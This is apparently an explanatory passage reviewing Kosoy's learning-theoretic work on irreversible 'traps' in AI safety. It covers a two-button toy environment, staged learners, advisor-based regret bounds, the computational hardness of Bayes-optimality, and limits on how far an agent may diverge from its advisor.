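These are good reasons to want a guarantee for each environment separately, but no such guarantee is possible for the two-button panel. Kosoy therefore has to narrow the class of environments or give the agent more information.

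### Knowledge that arrives before the trap

Her proposal for narrowing the class uses a sequence of increasingly powerful learners. The first falls into traps at a small rate ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, few enough that ε₀T₀ is far below 1. A more powerful learner can then use what the first has learned to explore further for T₁ steps, falling into traps at a small rate ε₁, and so on. The total chance of falling into a trap is at most ε₀T₀ + ε₁T₁ + … If the first rate is one in a million for 10,000 steps and the second is one in 100 million for a million steps, each stage adds at most 1%. This bound applies to the agent actually run, but somebody has to justify the rates before the exploration starts.

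On this picture, people have learned enough from safer parts of the world to know that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. Kosoy also suggested that humanity has survived partly because its environment makes it hard for a small group to lead everyone into a trap. The critic thought people avoid traps by thinking, and gave the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and policy knowledge that no one could discover alone in a lifetime.

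Kosoy replied that people inherit such knowledge from earlier generations. She also regarded CFCs as an easier case than risks that people must handle correctly on the first try because, as far as she knew, people acted only after some of the damage was apparent. A commenter on her later overview of the field argued that a theory that predicts a trap often predicts some less dangerous effect too, so people might anticipate the trap by testing the theory on that effect. The two-button panel allows no such safer test.

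The class is hard to define without circularity. Each version of the panel is learnable by itself, but the pair is not, so the assumption has to concern the whole prior. Kosoy admitted that this assumption might amount to just assuming that the prior is learnable. Requiring that some base policy avoids the traps doesn't solve this, because in any learnable class the learning algorithm itself is such a policy. The requirement becomes interesting only with a further restriction, such as a limit on the base policy's computation.

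The critic preferred to start from physics. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, most effects of a local action die out, and small systems can often serve as models of large ones. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and noted that several of them amount to saying that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies "too much optimization power". That condition is a serious limitation, because a very capable agent might violate it. The critic did not object to studying environments where knowledge arrives in time, but expected that ours is not one of them and would not call an agent safe if it could handle only those.

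### Knowledge from an advisor

If an advisor knows which button leads to Heaven, the agent can ask. The two hypotheses then also differ in what the advisor does, so the agent can tell them apart without risk, and the class becomes learnable. Kosoy uses such an advisor to obtain a regret bound that allows traps. Without such help, no guarantee is possible, as *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains: "The prior knowledge you have about the universe caps the utility you can guarantee".

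Kosoy has gradually weakened her assumptions about advisors. Her first theorem required the advisor's most likely action to be optimal, which the follow-up post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls "a rather strong assumption". The version with a rate requires only that the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap.

Every version still needs someone who already knows about the traps. If the advisor can only guess between the buttons, the agent's worst-case regret is 0.5 again. Kosoy acknowledged that adding an advisor seems to hide the difficulty in a different place. Humanity, treated as a single agent, has no outside advisor. Evolution has passed on some knowledge through DNA, but "somewhere this recursion must come to an end".

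An advisor must also understand the situations the agent creates. A commenter asked what happens if the agent is building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, and the agent would learn to do the same. Since a sensible advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, the agent would not either. She hoped someone could analyze this idea formally.

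### Other demands on the panel

A designer who stops requiring low regret in every environment can still make several weaker demands. In the version of the panel where the agent can walk away and earn 0.6 per step, suppose the designer's prior puts the probability that A leads to Heaven at 90%, while an advisor puts it at 55% and, if left alone, always walks away.

| Demand | What the agent may do | Chance of Hell under the designer's prior |
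|---|---|---|
| Regret below 0.4 in both environments | Impossible | – |
| Exact Bayes-optimality under the designer's prior | Press A | 10% |
| Expected value within 0.05 of Bayes-optimal | Usually press A, sometimes B | up to 15% |
| Optimality by the advisor's beliefs | Walk away | 0 |
| Best policy made of actions the advisor might take | Walk away | 0 |

The critic demands exact Bayes-optimality, which applies at every γ without a limit or a constant. But the designer must be able to defend the 90% figure, since the agent will certainly end up in Hell if B is the good button. The guarantee bounds regret in any one environment only by the average regret divided by that environment's prior weight.

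Traps also make the Bayes-optimal policy very hard to compute. Suppose an agent has to set a row of switches one after another, and each of its hypotheses is a rule such as "switch 2 up, or switch 5 down, or switch 9 up". The agent goes to Heaven as soon as one of its settings satisfies the true rule, and to Hell if it finishes the row without satisfying it. An agent that knew the true rule could easily satisfy it. But if all the rules are equally likely and the horizon is long, the Bayes-optimal agent must find the settings that satisfy as many rules as possible. This is a standard NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of switches and rules.

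Even getting close to the optimum is hard. Random settings satisfy each rule with probability seven eighths. Johan Håstad proved that, even if some settings satisfy every rule, it is NP-hard to find settings that satisfy noticeably more than seven eighths of them. On the hardest sets of rules, an agent with realistic computing power may therefore have a nearly 12.5% chance of ending up in Hell, while an agent with unlimited computing power would have none. In 2018 Kosoy suspected, without proof, that even approaching Bayes-optimality is computationally infeasible in general. This example supports her suspicion for classes that contain traps.

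Near Bayes-optimality constrains a real agent only if it comes with a stated tolerance. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires only that the agent's expected value under the prior approach the maximum as γ approaches one, so the agent may do anything at any single γ. A tolerance of 0.05 on the panel does restrict the agent, but it still lets the agent press B with probability 6.25%, which raises the chance of Hell from 10% to 15%. It also lets an agent ignore every hypothesis with a weight below 5%, which would include many of the dangers that a designer worries about.

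In a corollary to her 2017 theorem, Kosoy judges the agent by the advisor's beliefs, which treats the advisor's uncertainty like the coin inside the environment. The panel is then no longer a trap, and an agent that walks away has no regret. In her comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy defends this standard by arguing that building such an agent is the best possible strategy from the advisor's own perspective. The standard is sensible for a machine that has no other source of knowledge. However, the corollary holds only in the limit. Kosoy's later framework gives an explicit rate, but she noted that it is hard to adapt because it assumes that the agent can observe the environment's state. An advisor who is unsure which environment is real doesn't fit that assumption, so there is not yet a numerical bound on regret under this standard for a given γ.

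In the same comments, Kosoy suggests comparing the agent with the best policy made of "good enough" actions, where the advisor needs only some small chance of taking such an action. If her 2019 proof carries over, this standard would have an explicit rate. But the standard may be low. If the advisor always walks away, the agent meets it by walking away too, even though it would earn 0.4 more per step by pressing the right button.

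Small shortfalls also add up. To keep the total below 5% at H = 10,000, each good-enough action may lose at most 0.000005 of the normalised value, or a twentieth of one step's reward.

### Staying close to the advisor

An advisor who avoids every trap may not exist, and Kosoy wants to allow a small chance that following the advisor leads to disaster. One reason is that she expects an aligned AI to block unaligned ones, which the advisor could not do alone. She suggests restricting how far the agent's behaviour may diverge from the advisor's and asking for the best policy within that restriction.

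In the strictest version, no course of events may be more than K times as likely under the agent as under the advisor. If the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe during the whole run and K is 100, the agent's chance is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds at every γ, has no unknown constants, and covers harms that do not affect the reward. Unlike the agent of Plaut and colleagues, this agent may improve on its advisor.

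The same restriction limits how useful the agent can be. If the advisor would have a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping a dangerous AI, an agent with K = 100 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Applying the restriction to each action separately does not remove the trade-off between usefulness and safety, because an agent that may be twice as likely as the advisor to take each of 20 crucial actions can be about a million times as likely to take all of them. The critic's doubt about combining the two therefore still applies, although the designer can now see the trade-off in a single number.

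### Traps in Kosoy's programme since 2023

In the 2023 overview of her research programme, Kosoy describes two unsolved problems that traps create. First, Bayes-optimality becomes intractable, even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states each. Second, it is unclear how to define learnability and learning rates. She considers the second problem especially acute with several agents, because agents remember. If an agent breaks a promise and nobody can erase the others' memory of it, the agent can never return to the earlier state.

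Kosoy proposes studying an agent that can run programs and observe their outputs, as well as act in the outside world. Running most programs does no irreversible harm, so the agent could learn about computation by trial and error and use what it learns to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour outside. She used to call this idea "Turing RL", but dropped the name because reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is learnable. She also proposes studying an agent that starts from actions it knows to be safe and uses them to find more safe actions. She expects that with a rich prior such discoveries can at best be approximate, and that if the agent may also try risky actions, guaranteeing any kind of optimality is probably intractable.

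This brings her closer to the critic. In 2018 she considered replacing regret bounds with an approach to Bayes-optimality, but her intuition was that this would be "the wrong way to go". By 2023 she was targeting Bayes-optimality in two of her directions on traps, though she still listed guarantees for individual environments among the key problems. A later review of the overview reports active research in several directions, but too few researchers for the open problems that are ready to be worked on.

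Kosoy's proposal for approximation algorithms comes closest to a requirement that could be checked at a fixed γ. It fixes a prior and a baseline policy, and measures what fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline an agent achieves. On the panel, if the baseline is walking away, it earns 0.6 and the Bayes-optimal policy earns 0.9 under the designer's prior. An agent with an expected value of 0.75 therefore achieves half of the possible improvement. It could do this by tossing a fair coin to choose between pressing A and walking away, which would halve the chance of Hell to 5%.
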